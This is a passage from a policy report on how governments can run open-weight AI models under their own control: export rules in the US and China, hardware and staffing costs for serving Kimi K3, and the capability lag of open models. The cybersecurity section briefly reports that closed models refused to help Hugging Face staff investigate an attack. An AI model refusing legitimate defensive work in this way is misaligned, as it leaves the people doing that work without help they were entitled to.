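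A host or foundation can also exclude contributors while leaving the code free to download. In October 2024 the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on which most servers run, removed about a dozen Russians from their list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. The Russians could still download Linux but lost their formal role in deciding what went into it.

### Developers that stop releasing

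Losing a distribution channel is a nuisance for a country that has prepared, but losing access to new versions is more serious, because open models are harder to keep improving without their original developer than open-source software is. When the company behind Redis, a widely used database, put new versions under a more restrictive licence in March 2024, former contributors continued developing the last free version as Valkey, for which they needed programmers and time. Users of an open model can fine-tune its last release, but a much better successor requires a new training run, which only a few organisations can afford.

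Many governments are exposed to this risk. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 model projects in the index that disclose their method, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. More than half therefore depend to some degree on another developer's releases.

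Meta was long the most prominent of these developers. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open source "the path forward" for AI. A year later he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, less than two years after the essay, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, as a closed product. No government had ordered it to do so, and the company said it hoped to open later versions.

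Chinese companies are divided over whether to publish their models. Cheung and Wang note that Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sells access to it, while ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. They cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to publish everything and managers wanted more API revenue. Z.ai's flagship was closed in 2024, but the company switched to publishing its models after seeing the attention DeepSeek gained by publishing R1. Its product director, Li Zixuan, explained that a Chinese company cannot win customers in America without publishing its models, because "people just don't accept your API".

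That is a reason to publish while a company is little known or distrusted, but it weakens as the company's reputation grows. Meta also gained from openness while it was trying to catch up. A middle power should expect other developers to reconsider openness once they have something they can sell at a high price.

So far other developers have filled the gaps. Singapore's national programme built earlier models on Llama and Gemma, and a recent one on Qwen. This substitution works as long as several developers keep publishing models, and most of the strongest ones are now in one country.

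### The American debate about Chinese open models

Kimi K3's strong results in July 2026 set off a dispute in Washington. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes what looked like a coordinated signal from the administration. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the developer, Moonshot, of "large scale distillation against U.S. models" (distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". A few days later, Moonshot published K3's weights anyway, a day ahead of schedule.

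The Entity List names foreign organisations that others may not supply with American technology without a licence, but it does not stop anyone from using what those organisations publish. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face still used its model to investigate the attack of July 2026. Financial sanctions could go further and make American companies afraid to host or support a Chinese model. Cheung and Wang report that by July people in Washington were also discussing banning open-weight models based on their country of origin and requiring labels that show where a model came from.

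Supporters of restrictions make two arguments besides theft. According to CNAS (2026), the Chinese military's use of these models endangers Americans, and their popularity with American firms is driving out America's own open developers. Uren opposes a ban because the models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have helped defend against cyberattacks. He also doubts that distillation explains K3's performance, and cites Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI and so has no reason to flatter a competitor. There are commercial interests on both sides, since closed developers lose customers to free models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

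The threats do not seem to have led to a ban. At the end of October, Vagle was still discussing how the United States should design a licensing regime for weights if it wanted one. A ban would mainly bind Americans. A ministry in Europe or Africa could keep its copy of a Chinese model and download the next one from ModelScope, but it might have to do without Hugging Face and American cloud companies.

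In November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting the best Nvidia chips in other countries because they cannot freely import them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. A partial loss would presumably cause a shorter delay. If Moonshot does lose all access and the estimate is roughly right, this US rule could halve the rate at which a third country building on Moonshot's Kimi models gets new ones, even though the rule doesn't restrict downloads.

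### China's draft export catalogue

Beijing can stop Chinese releases more directly, because it has authority over the developers. In July 2026 the Chinese Commerce Ministry reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on closed and open models. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) describes proposals for simple licences for weaker models and closer control of stronger ones. According to CNAS, the strictest option was to bar public release.

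Chinese scholars had already been arguing for restrictions. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers only file a notice for basic models, undergo a security assessment for frontier models, and in principle not publish technology related to national security.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November.

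Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the annex item by item. A large model falls into the restricted class if it meets any one of these tests:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations when the developer exports it.

The ministry names no models, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a successor of the same size would meet the second test. The last test will cover the models other countries most want, however small they become. The restricted list also includes some advanced agents, chip designs and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips.

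The outright bans are narrower. One covers models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and offered as a service. Another covers agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A third covers AI that generates and mutates malicious code.

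The draft would treat open weights differently depending on when and how a model leaves China. The ministry's spokesperson explained the main cases to Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | No control |
| Downloads weights from a new open release | The developer needs a licence, which is automatic |
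| Has a Chinese company install it on local servers | The company needs a licence |
| Uses it on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | The company needs a licence, which can be automatic |
| Uses it through an API or app | No control |

The first row means that the ministry does not intend to pursue copies already in circulation. In the second, which matters more for future supply, the ministry promises that developers will be able to release a model almost as soon as they report it. The American encryption rules after 2000 similarly allowed free publication once the authorities knew about it. The promise can hardly extend to banned technologies, which nobody may export.

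The Chinese draft treats APIs in almost the opposite way to the American directive of June. The United States treated access to a hosted model as an export, while China would leave hosted access unrestricted and control the transfer of the technology itself. If China ever enforced its licences strictly, foreign customers could still rent its best models but would lose the option of holding their own copies.

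For now the ministry is allowing releases. Since 16 October companies have had to register before they export a listed technology, but they don't need a licence to register. A week later Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The registration covered both recent models and ones the company still expected to release, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet.

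CNAS, introducing Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, calls the draft a sign of "a potential shift" in Beijing's support for open weights. Two weeks before the draft, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable. The ministry, however, calls the revision routine and says that most AI technology will remain free to export.

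The text supports a reading between these. It still allows open releases, but the government would get advance notice of each important one and could later refuse it a licence. Beijing has used the same catalogue as leverage before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, it added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, and the sale then needed Chinese approval. The draft also promises easier terms to members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in July with 29 founding members. This preference is a mild form of sorting countries into camps, which Yuyuan Tantian criticises Washington for doing.

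Beijing still has good reasons to keep allowing open releases. These releases encourage developers everywhere to improve Chinese models, give Chinese chipmakers something to design for, and help make up for a shortage of computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that fear of dissidents is unlikely to change this, because the authorities already control online life closely. A model that makes serious cyberattacks easy is more likely to prompt a crackdown, and Uren expects Chinese officials to lose patience for that reason.

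### What "cannot be revoked" covers

Suppose the health ministry has downloaded a model under Apache 2.0, stored copies of the weights and the software in two places it controls, and runs the model on its own servers. If the developer then switches to closed models, Hugging Face removes the files, and the US and China both ban further releases, the ministry's chatbot will still answer questions about vaccination. The ministry may also keep fine-tuning the model and give it to a neighbouring country that has none. The phrase "cannot be revoked" is accurate for all of these uses.

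But it covers only that version. The ministry will get no successor or fixes from the developer, and each year its model will fall further behind those that others are using. If it had chosen Llama 4, its right to use even the old version would depend on Meta's terms. If it had rented the model from an American host, it could lose the service as quickly as Fable's customers did, at least until it found another host.

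Most of the precautions are cheap: a standard licence, a mirror made on the day of release, and regular tests of a second model from a different developer, preferably in a different country. None of them produces a new version of the model. To build one, a group of countries would do best to start from a fully open model, and they would need the chips and people to keep developing it.

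## What does a country need to run an open model under its own control?

To use an open model under its own control, a government needs a stored copy of the weights, chips, electricity, software to run the model, people to operate and test it, and a rehearsed plan for switching to it when a foreign service stops. These needs depend mainly on the size of the model and the number of users.

### Fitting the weights onto chips

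Kimi K3 is a demanding example. Moonshot published most of its 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each and kept the rest at higher precision. The resulting file is 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips. A ministry's lawyers should read the licence before the ministry downloads the model, because Moonshot uses its own licence rather than a standard one, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

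To run the model, the ministry has to fit the weights into the fast memory attached to accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its layers contain 896 small networks, called experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Producing each token uses about 104 billion parameters, so the chips have to read at least 52 gigabytes. Reading that much from a drive at 10 gigabytes a second would take at least five seconds per token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in the fast memory at once.

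The minimum number of chips is the size of the model's file divided by the memory of one chip. Manufacturers usually sell chips in servers of eight, which raises the number in practice.

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed to hold 1.56 TB | Chips needed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (one server) |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 (two servers) |
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 (four servers), and very slow |

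Eight B200s fall only 25 gigabytes short of the memory the model needs. Spheron warns that a buyer who relied on the 1.4-terabyte estimate would discover the shortfall partway through loading the model.

The chips also need memory for the conversations in progress. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), written by developers of a program for running models, gives figures for a group of eight chips. Each chip uses about 54 megabytes per conversation. The simplest arrangement also copies the tokens to every chip, which takes another 27 kilobytes per token on each. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore takes roughly 2.8 gigabytes on every chip. With this arrangement, the eight chips in LMSYS's test had room for 1.5 million tokens, or fifteen such conversations. Dividing the tokens among the chips instead raised the limit to 12.2 million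 tokens.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends at least 64 accelerator chips with fast links between them, eight times the minimum. With eight chips, each holds 112 experts from every mixture-of-experts layer and about 195 gigabytes of weights. With 64, each holds only 14 experts per layer, which leaves more memory for conversations. The weights per chip usually shrink less than eightfold, because operators copy some other parts of the model onto every chip. With 64 chips, each expert also serves more users at a time, so a chip reads the expert's weights once for many tokens.

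The model can run on eight chips, so the advice is about the cost of each answer. How much the larger group helps depends on the model and the work. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* found that, on Moonshot's older K2 models, chips in a 72-chip rack each produced 3.6 times as many tokens as chips of the same generation in ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) found an advantage of only 32% on K3.

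### A service for 100,000 officials

Suppose a government wants to offer K3 to 100,000 officials, each of whom uses 50,000 tokens a day, counting both input and output. That is about 37,000 English words, most of them in documents that officials want summarised or checked. Together, the officials use 5 billion tokens a day, or about 58,000 a second on average. If all the use is spread evenly over an eight-hour working day, the service has to handle about 174,000 tokens a second.

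Published measurements of K3's speed differ widely, and so do the numbers of chips they imply:

- SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) reports 6,083 tokens a second per chip, with each user receiving 50 a second. At that rate 29 chips would be enough.
- LMSYS reports 2,633 tokens a second per chip on the closely related GB300, which implies 66 chips.
- Spheron ran the successor model, K3.1 Pro, on one server of eight B300s and got 2,073 tokens of output a second with 64 requests at once. If a fifth of the officials' tokens are output, the government would need 17 such servers, or 136 chips.

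The first figure is too optimistic for office work. SemiAnalysis measured it by replaying the sessions of coding agents, which send almost the same long text again at every step. According to vLLM (2026), more than 96% of the input in that test repeats text the chips have already processed, which takes little extra computation. The last figure is probably too pessimistic, because the server could have taken more requests at once. LMSYS's figure is a reasonable basis for planning, and it also fits the hardware, since Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72.

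A government that needs the service to survive a fire or a power failure would put a second rack in another city, for a total of 144 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, or $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that price, the two racks would cost about $4.3 million to $7.2 million, though a small buyer would probably pay more because it has less bargaining power.

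The two racks would together draw 190 to 260 kilowatts. Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer, draws about twenty times as much. At an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running both racks all year would cost $250,000 to $340,000. Even at twice that price, electricity would be a smaller expense than the chips. The practical difficulty is supplying that much power in one place and removing the heat. A single rack draws around 100 kilowatts or more, far beyond what an ordinary server room can cool.

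### The same service on a small model

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each. It runs on one H200 or B200, according to NVIDIA's *Running a High Performance GPT-OSS-120B Inference Server with TensorRT-LLM*. It is far cheaper to run than K3. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* lists 44,489 tokens a second on a single B200, so four B200s could serve all 100,000 officials at the busiest time of day. But it is a much weaker model than K3, and the next section discusses what users lose by falling back on models of different quality.

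| | Kimi K3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 1.56 TB | About 60 GB |
| Chips needed at peak | 66 GB300s | 4 B200s |
| What the government buys for two sites | Two racks, 144 chips | Two servers, 16 chips |
| Price of the hardware | $4.3–7.2 million | $0.5–0.8 million |
| Electricity per year | $250,000–340,000 | $27,000–38,000 |

The prices for both models use the same cost per chip and the same assumed electricity price. The two speed tests were not identical, so the difference between the models is approximate, but it is large enough that even a considerable error would not eliminate it.

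### Software, staff and evaluation

vLLM's server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so existing applications can usually connect to it. But the software depends on other software from the chip's maker. vLLM's *Kimi K3* tells users of Nvidia chips to install a particular packaged version, which needs a recent Nvidia driver. A government should therefore store the package and the driver with the weights, and check that it can start the model from those copies on a machine with no internet connection. AMD's chips are an alternative. On K3, however, the MI355X managed only about a quarter of the B300's speed in SemiAnalysis' ranking. AMD is also an American company, so buying from it protects a government against Nvidia's decisions but not against Washington's.

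An engineer has to be on duty at all hours in case the service fails, which takes about five employees once holidays and illness are counted. Keeping two on duty would take ten, and the government might employ another ten to adapt the model, test it and help the ministries that use it. At an assumed $150,000 each, those twenty people would cost $3 million a year. The K3 hardware costs between $1.1 million and $1.8 million a year when spread over four years, so staff are the largest expense. Staff would account for an even larger share of the small model's cost, because it needs nearly as many people.

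With electricity, the K3 service would cost about $4.3 million to $5.1 million a year, or less than $55 per official. Renting K3 from Moonshot for 250 working days would cost $4.3 million to $6.8 million at list prices, if a fifth of the tokens are output. The lower figure assumes that 90% of the input repeats earlier text, for which Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal price. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 would cost about $18 million at list prices, without a discount for repeated text. A government that uses K3 every day therefore pays little or nothing extra to run it at home, while keeping K3 in reserve adds about a quarter to the bill of a government that uses Fable. These estimates exclude buildings and assume that the racks are busy during office hours, so a pilot with a few hundred users would cost far more per answer.

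Evaluation means checking that the model's answers are good enough for the work, and the government has to repeat it whenever the model, the software or the chips change. The health ministry's test could consist of several hundred questions about vaccination, with answers approved by its doctors. Faults in the serving software are easy to miss. LMSYS's engineers describe an early version of one component for K3 whose output looked correct while the model's internal state drifted from the correct values. A ministry that read only a few sample answers would have missed this fault, which the engineers found and fixed.

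### Practising the switch

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback, ideally running in their own country. They want security-critical services to regularly test switching from the foreign API to the domestic model. A withdrawal like that of June 2026 would then leave users with a weaker service instead of none.

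The switch can cause faults even if it only requires sending the same requests to a different address. Moonshot warns that if K3 takes over a session that another model began, its output may become highly unstable, so users would have to start their conversations again. The vLLM project says that K3 occasionally makes formatting mistakes when it calls other programs, and advises operators to check each call and retry if necessary. Engineers can manage faults like these if they find them in advance.

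It would be useful for the government to run an exercise in which it blocks the foreign service during a busy morning, moves everyone to the domestic model, and records how long the change took, which applications broke and how many test questions the fallback got wrong. An exercise at night would probably miss the most likely failure, too little capacity. At LMSYS's speed, one eight-chip server could serve only about 12,000 of the 100,000 officials. A government that cannot afford two full racks could reserve K3 for officials with the most difficult or urgent work and give the rest gpt-oss-120b. That would take one server for each model, or 16 chips in all.

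Renting extra chips in an emergency is a poor substitute for securing them in advance. Spheron reports that in one afternoon in 2026, the short-notice price of H100s doubled and its standard offers of H100s, H200s and B300s disappeared. If the United States cut off many countries at once, they would all be looking for chips at the same time.

### What Woodward and Rogoyski think is attainable

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that training frontier models is out of reach for countries that start with little domestic AI capability. They list four things these countries could afford instead.

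| Form of sovereignty | What it involves | Indicative cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestically controlled computers running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws access |
| Data and governance | National control of data, and legal power to audit AI systems in use | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
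| National models | Fine-tuning open-weight models for national languages and priority fields | Less than $10 million per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and training people to operate and adapt AI | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The country cannot judge or make use of AI |

The costs are given as orders of magnitude, without the calculations behind them. The two K3 racks cost much less than the range for inference, but they serve only 100,000 people and do not cover power stations, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. For a million users, the same calculation gives $43 million to $72 million for chips, which is within the range. Evaluation and talent may cost the most over time, because the country has to pay for them every year.

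### The dependences that remain

A country that buys all this still depends on imported chips, and the American government can attach conditions to their sale. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology. The United States imposed another such condition in November 2026, when it introduced chip licences.

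Old chips also become too slow for new large models. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, cannot calculate with 4-bit weights without converting them first. Spheron cites a deployment of K3 on 32 H100s that gave a single user 5.8 tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads, and 14 a second across four users. The H100 still works well for small models. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* reports 8,973 tokens a second. A country that stops buying chips can therefore keep its present service, but it may be unable to run the next generation of large models at a useful speed.

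Foreign-owned clouds are the weakest point. Customers who used Fable through the big cloud companies in June 2026 lost access along with everyone else, because the US government's order bound Anthropic, the model's supplier. An open model in the same data centre would have kept running, because no one needs permission to serve it. But the US government could direct its next order at the cloud company. Many national projects are exposed to this risk. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

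Losing access to a foreign model and losing chip imports take different amounts of time to affect users. Critics overlook this when they conclude that running a free model on imported chips leaves a country no more independent than before.

| What a foreign company or government withdraws | When users notice | What the country can do |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Within hours | Switch to another model, if one is ready |
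| Servers in a foreign-owned cloud | At once, if the company suspends the account | Load its own copy of the weights elsewhere, if it has chips |
| Updates to software and drivers | Probably after months, as faults and security flaws accumulate | Keep running the stored versions, isolated from the internet |
| Sales of new chips | After a year or more | Ration use, or move some users to smaller models |

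Chips that a country has installed keep working after the seller stops supplying more. Even if a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 69 of the 144 would still work after seven years, enough to serve the officials at peak demand. Growth in demand is the more pressing problem. If officials doubled their use every year, the two racks together would reach their limit in little more than a year, leaving no spare capacity at the second site.

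This comparison assumes that nobody can disable the chips from abroad. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips contain no "kill switches", but some members of Congress were then proposing that exported chips verify their location. Such a law could give the US government a way to act against chips already installed. Buyers would have to settle this before paying, when they have the most bargaining power.

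## How much capability is lost by falling back on open models?

A government that replaces a closed foreign model with its own copy of an open one keeps its service running, but on a weaker model. Published estimates of the gap range from about two to ten months of progress. They vary because researchers measure the gap in different ways, and because it is wider for some kinds of work than for others.

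### Points, months and dollars

The simplest way to measure the loss is to compare the scores of open and closed models on the same day. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) did this for 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. But a health ministry can learn little from the 31-point gap between the best closed and open models about how many more mistakes its chatbot would make.

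Raschka therefore converted each score into a time lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. Ergo was 177 days behind, or nearly six months. A government that ruled out Chinese models would have faced about twice the lag.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. If a ministry took two months to test and install the model, the model would be about four months behind when it entered service.

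In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared what open models and Anthropic's models cost to use on cybersecurity tasks. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $0.28. The comparison leaves out every task that only the stronger model can do, so it favours the open models.

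The gap can look negligible or substantial depending on how it is measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that open models have "caught up", citing a September comparison in which the best one was three points behind the closed leader on another Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price. It also estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, campaigns for open source, which may explain why it put the three-point gap in the headline.

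### Why the estimates disagree

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open model then available with earlier closed models, and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This method favours open models because it disregards closed-model leads that are not statistically significant. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The best open model trailed the best closed model by an average of 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or eight months, depending on how it is measured.

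Results also depend on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a study on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Epoch sees the same pattern and suggests that open developers may work harder to raise their scores on public tests. A government's own work resembles a private test, since no developer has trained a model on its ministries' case files. A government would be prudent to expect a lag nearer the top of the range until it has run its own evaluation.

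The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but in cybersecurity it was similar to one from February 2026.

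Nobody has established whether the gap is shrinking. The LessWrong study found it smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on a different index, shows the gap at its widest one month earlier, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek released V3, and narrowing since. A single release can evidently shift the gap by several months, so the trend depends on the starting date. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95.

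### Cybersecurity

Evaluators have studied the gap most closely in cybersecurity. On short tasks, AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, which require long planning, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Barry used Epoch's cybersecurity index rather than AISI's tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

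Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that AISI and CAISI released on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot published the model's weights. On a benchmark of 41 recent software vulnerabilities, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. K3 achieved the most serious result on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

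These differences look large for a model that was only about three months behind on a general index. One reason may be that long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step 93% of the time would complete the attack in about one in ten attempts, while one that succeeded 98.7% of the time would complete it in about two in three. The same arithmetic applies to harmless work with many steps, such as processing a benefits claim.

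The assessment has two main weaknesses. K3's overall score rests on a single benchmark, so the margin of error is wide. The evaluators also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. The practical gap may therefore be smaller for defenders. In July, for example, closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate an attack.

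### Good enough, or better than an opponent's

For much government work, a model only has to be good enough. Once a ministry's chatbot answers questions about vaccination correctly, a stronger model adds little. Mozilla estimates that both open and closed models can do tasks that would take a skilled person less than eight hours, and that closed models lead on tasks of eight to twelve hours. These estimates are based on the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so an official would still have to check the results.

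One AI investor predicted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. The other 5% may account for far more than 5% of the value. The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that open models make a task very cheap once they can do it, while the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". A country that uses only open models would get each of these new uses some months late.

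Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*, suggests that "good enough" technology that a country controls may outlast smarter models that come with conditions. This is plausible for the chatbot, but much less so when an opponent has a better model. Cyber defenders have to find and repair a flaw before an attacker uses it. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that AI is shortening the time they have to do so.

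Early access to a closed model gives defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later GLM-5.3 made similarly strong cyber abilities available to anyone, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

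A country that relies entirely on open models has no such head start, because it gets each new model on the same day as criminals. It still benefits when others repair widely used software, if it installs the updates, but nobody else is likely to check the code of its tax system. It would be at a greater disadvantage against an intelligence service with access to unreleased models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that, for now, most successful intrusions exploit basic security failings. Prompt updates and strong passwords may therefore protect a ministry more than a better model would.

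### Could the gap widen?

The price of any given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's September 2026 study estimated that the price falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs a ministry $1 million this year would cost about $77,000 next year. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. So if a task needs only a fixed level of performance, a country can wait a year and pay a small fraction of today's price.

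The Tony Blair Institute argues that the case for open source would hold even if open models fell further behind closed ones, because adoption depends on efficiency and adaptability as well as capability. This is persuasive for ordinary public services, but not for tasks where the model has to match an opponent's.

There are several reasons to expect a wider gap. Raschka and Epoch both caution that laboratories may have stronger models than the ones they sell. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about six months behind in December instead of three. American developers also have far more computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*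 (2026) adds that closed developers might pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. The developer of a downloaded model sees much less of that feedback.

AI-assisted research could have a larger effect. Laboratories use their best models to write code and run experiments, and Stewart says OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. If this doubled the pace of progress, a three-month lag would be as large a gap in capability as a six-month lag is today. Open developers could also work faster with the models they have, so the lag in months might not change. They would fall further behind only if the speed-up depended on having the latest model. The evidence on automation is still mixed. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work and concluded that they could not yet do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

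Both forecasts could be right. Open models may become good enough for nearly all of today's work even as they fall further behind the best closed models.

### A permanent lag or an occasional cut-off

A government that uses an open model every day is always affected by its lag behind closed models, while one that rents a closed model and keeps an open one in reserve is affected only during a cut-off. If cut-offs occur *f* times a year and last *D* days each, a government that rents a closed model without a fallback loses *f* × *D* ÷ 365 of the service's annual value. A government that uses the open model all year loses a fraction *d* of that value, where *d* is how much less useful the open model is. It therefore loses more than the government without a fallback if *d* is greater than *f* × *D* ÷ 365.

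This example assumes that the service for 100,000 officials from the previous section is worth $300 million a year on Fable, or $3,000 per official, and 10% less on K3. It also assumes that all American models are cut off once every two years for 18 days, the length of the June 2026 controls. Each cut-off then costs a government without a fallback $14.8 million, or $7.4 million a year on average. A government with K3 in reserve loses one day of value while it switches and 10% of the value for the next 17 days, which adds up to 2.7 days of value instead of 18. The annual bills are roughly $18 million for Fable and $5 million for K3.

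| Policy | Expected loss of value per year | Change in the annual bill | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent Fable, with no fallback | $7.4 million | None | $7.4 million |
| Use K3 every day | $30 million | $13 million less | $17 million |
| Rent Fable and keep K3 in reserve | $1.1 million | $5 million more | $6.1 million |

The reserve is the cheapest option, but only by a small margin. If an 18-day cut-off happened only once every three years, the reserve would no longer pay for itself. It is most valuable in a long interruption. Six months without any service would cost $148 million, compared with about $16 million on K3, so even a 4% annual chance of such a cut-off would justify the reserve. K3 would probably fall further behind closed models during those six months, but the gap would have to become very large before having no model was the better option.

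Using K3 every day gives the smallest overall loss if it reduces the service's value to officials by less than about 6%. That may well be true of a vaccination chatbot, and the ministry can check by giving both models the same test questions. In cyber defence, however, a small disadvantage can decide whether an attack succeeds, which favours using the best closed model while it is available. A tested fallback also matters more there, because an adversary would have good reason to attack during a cut-off.

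## Does using open models replace one foreign dependence with another?

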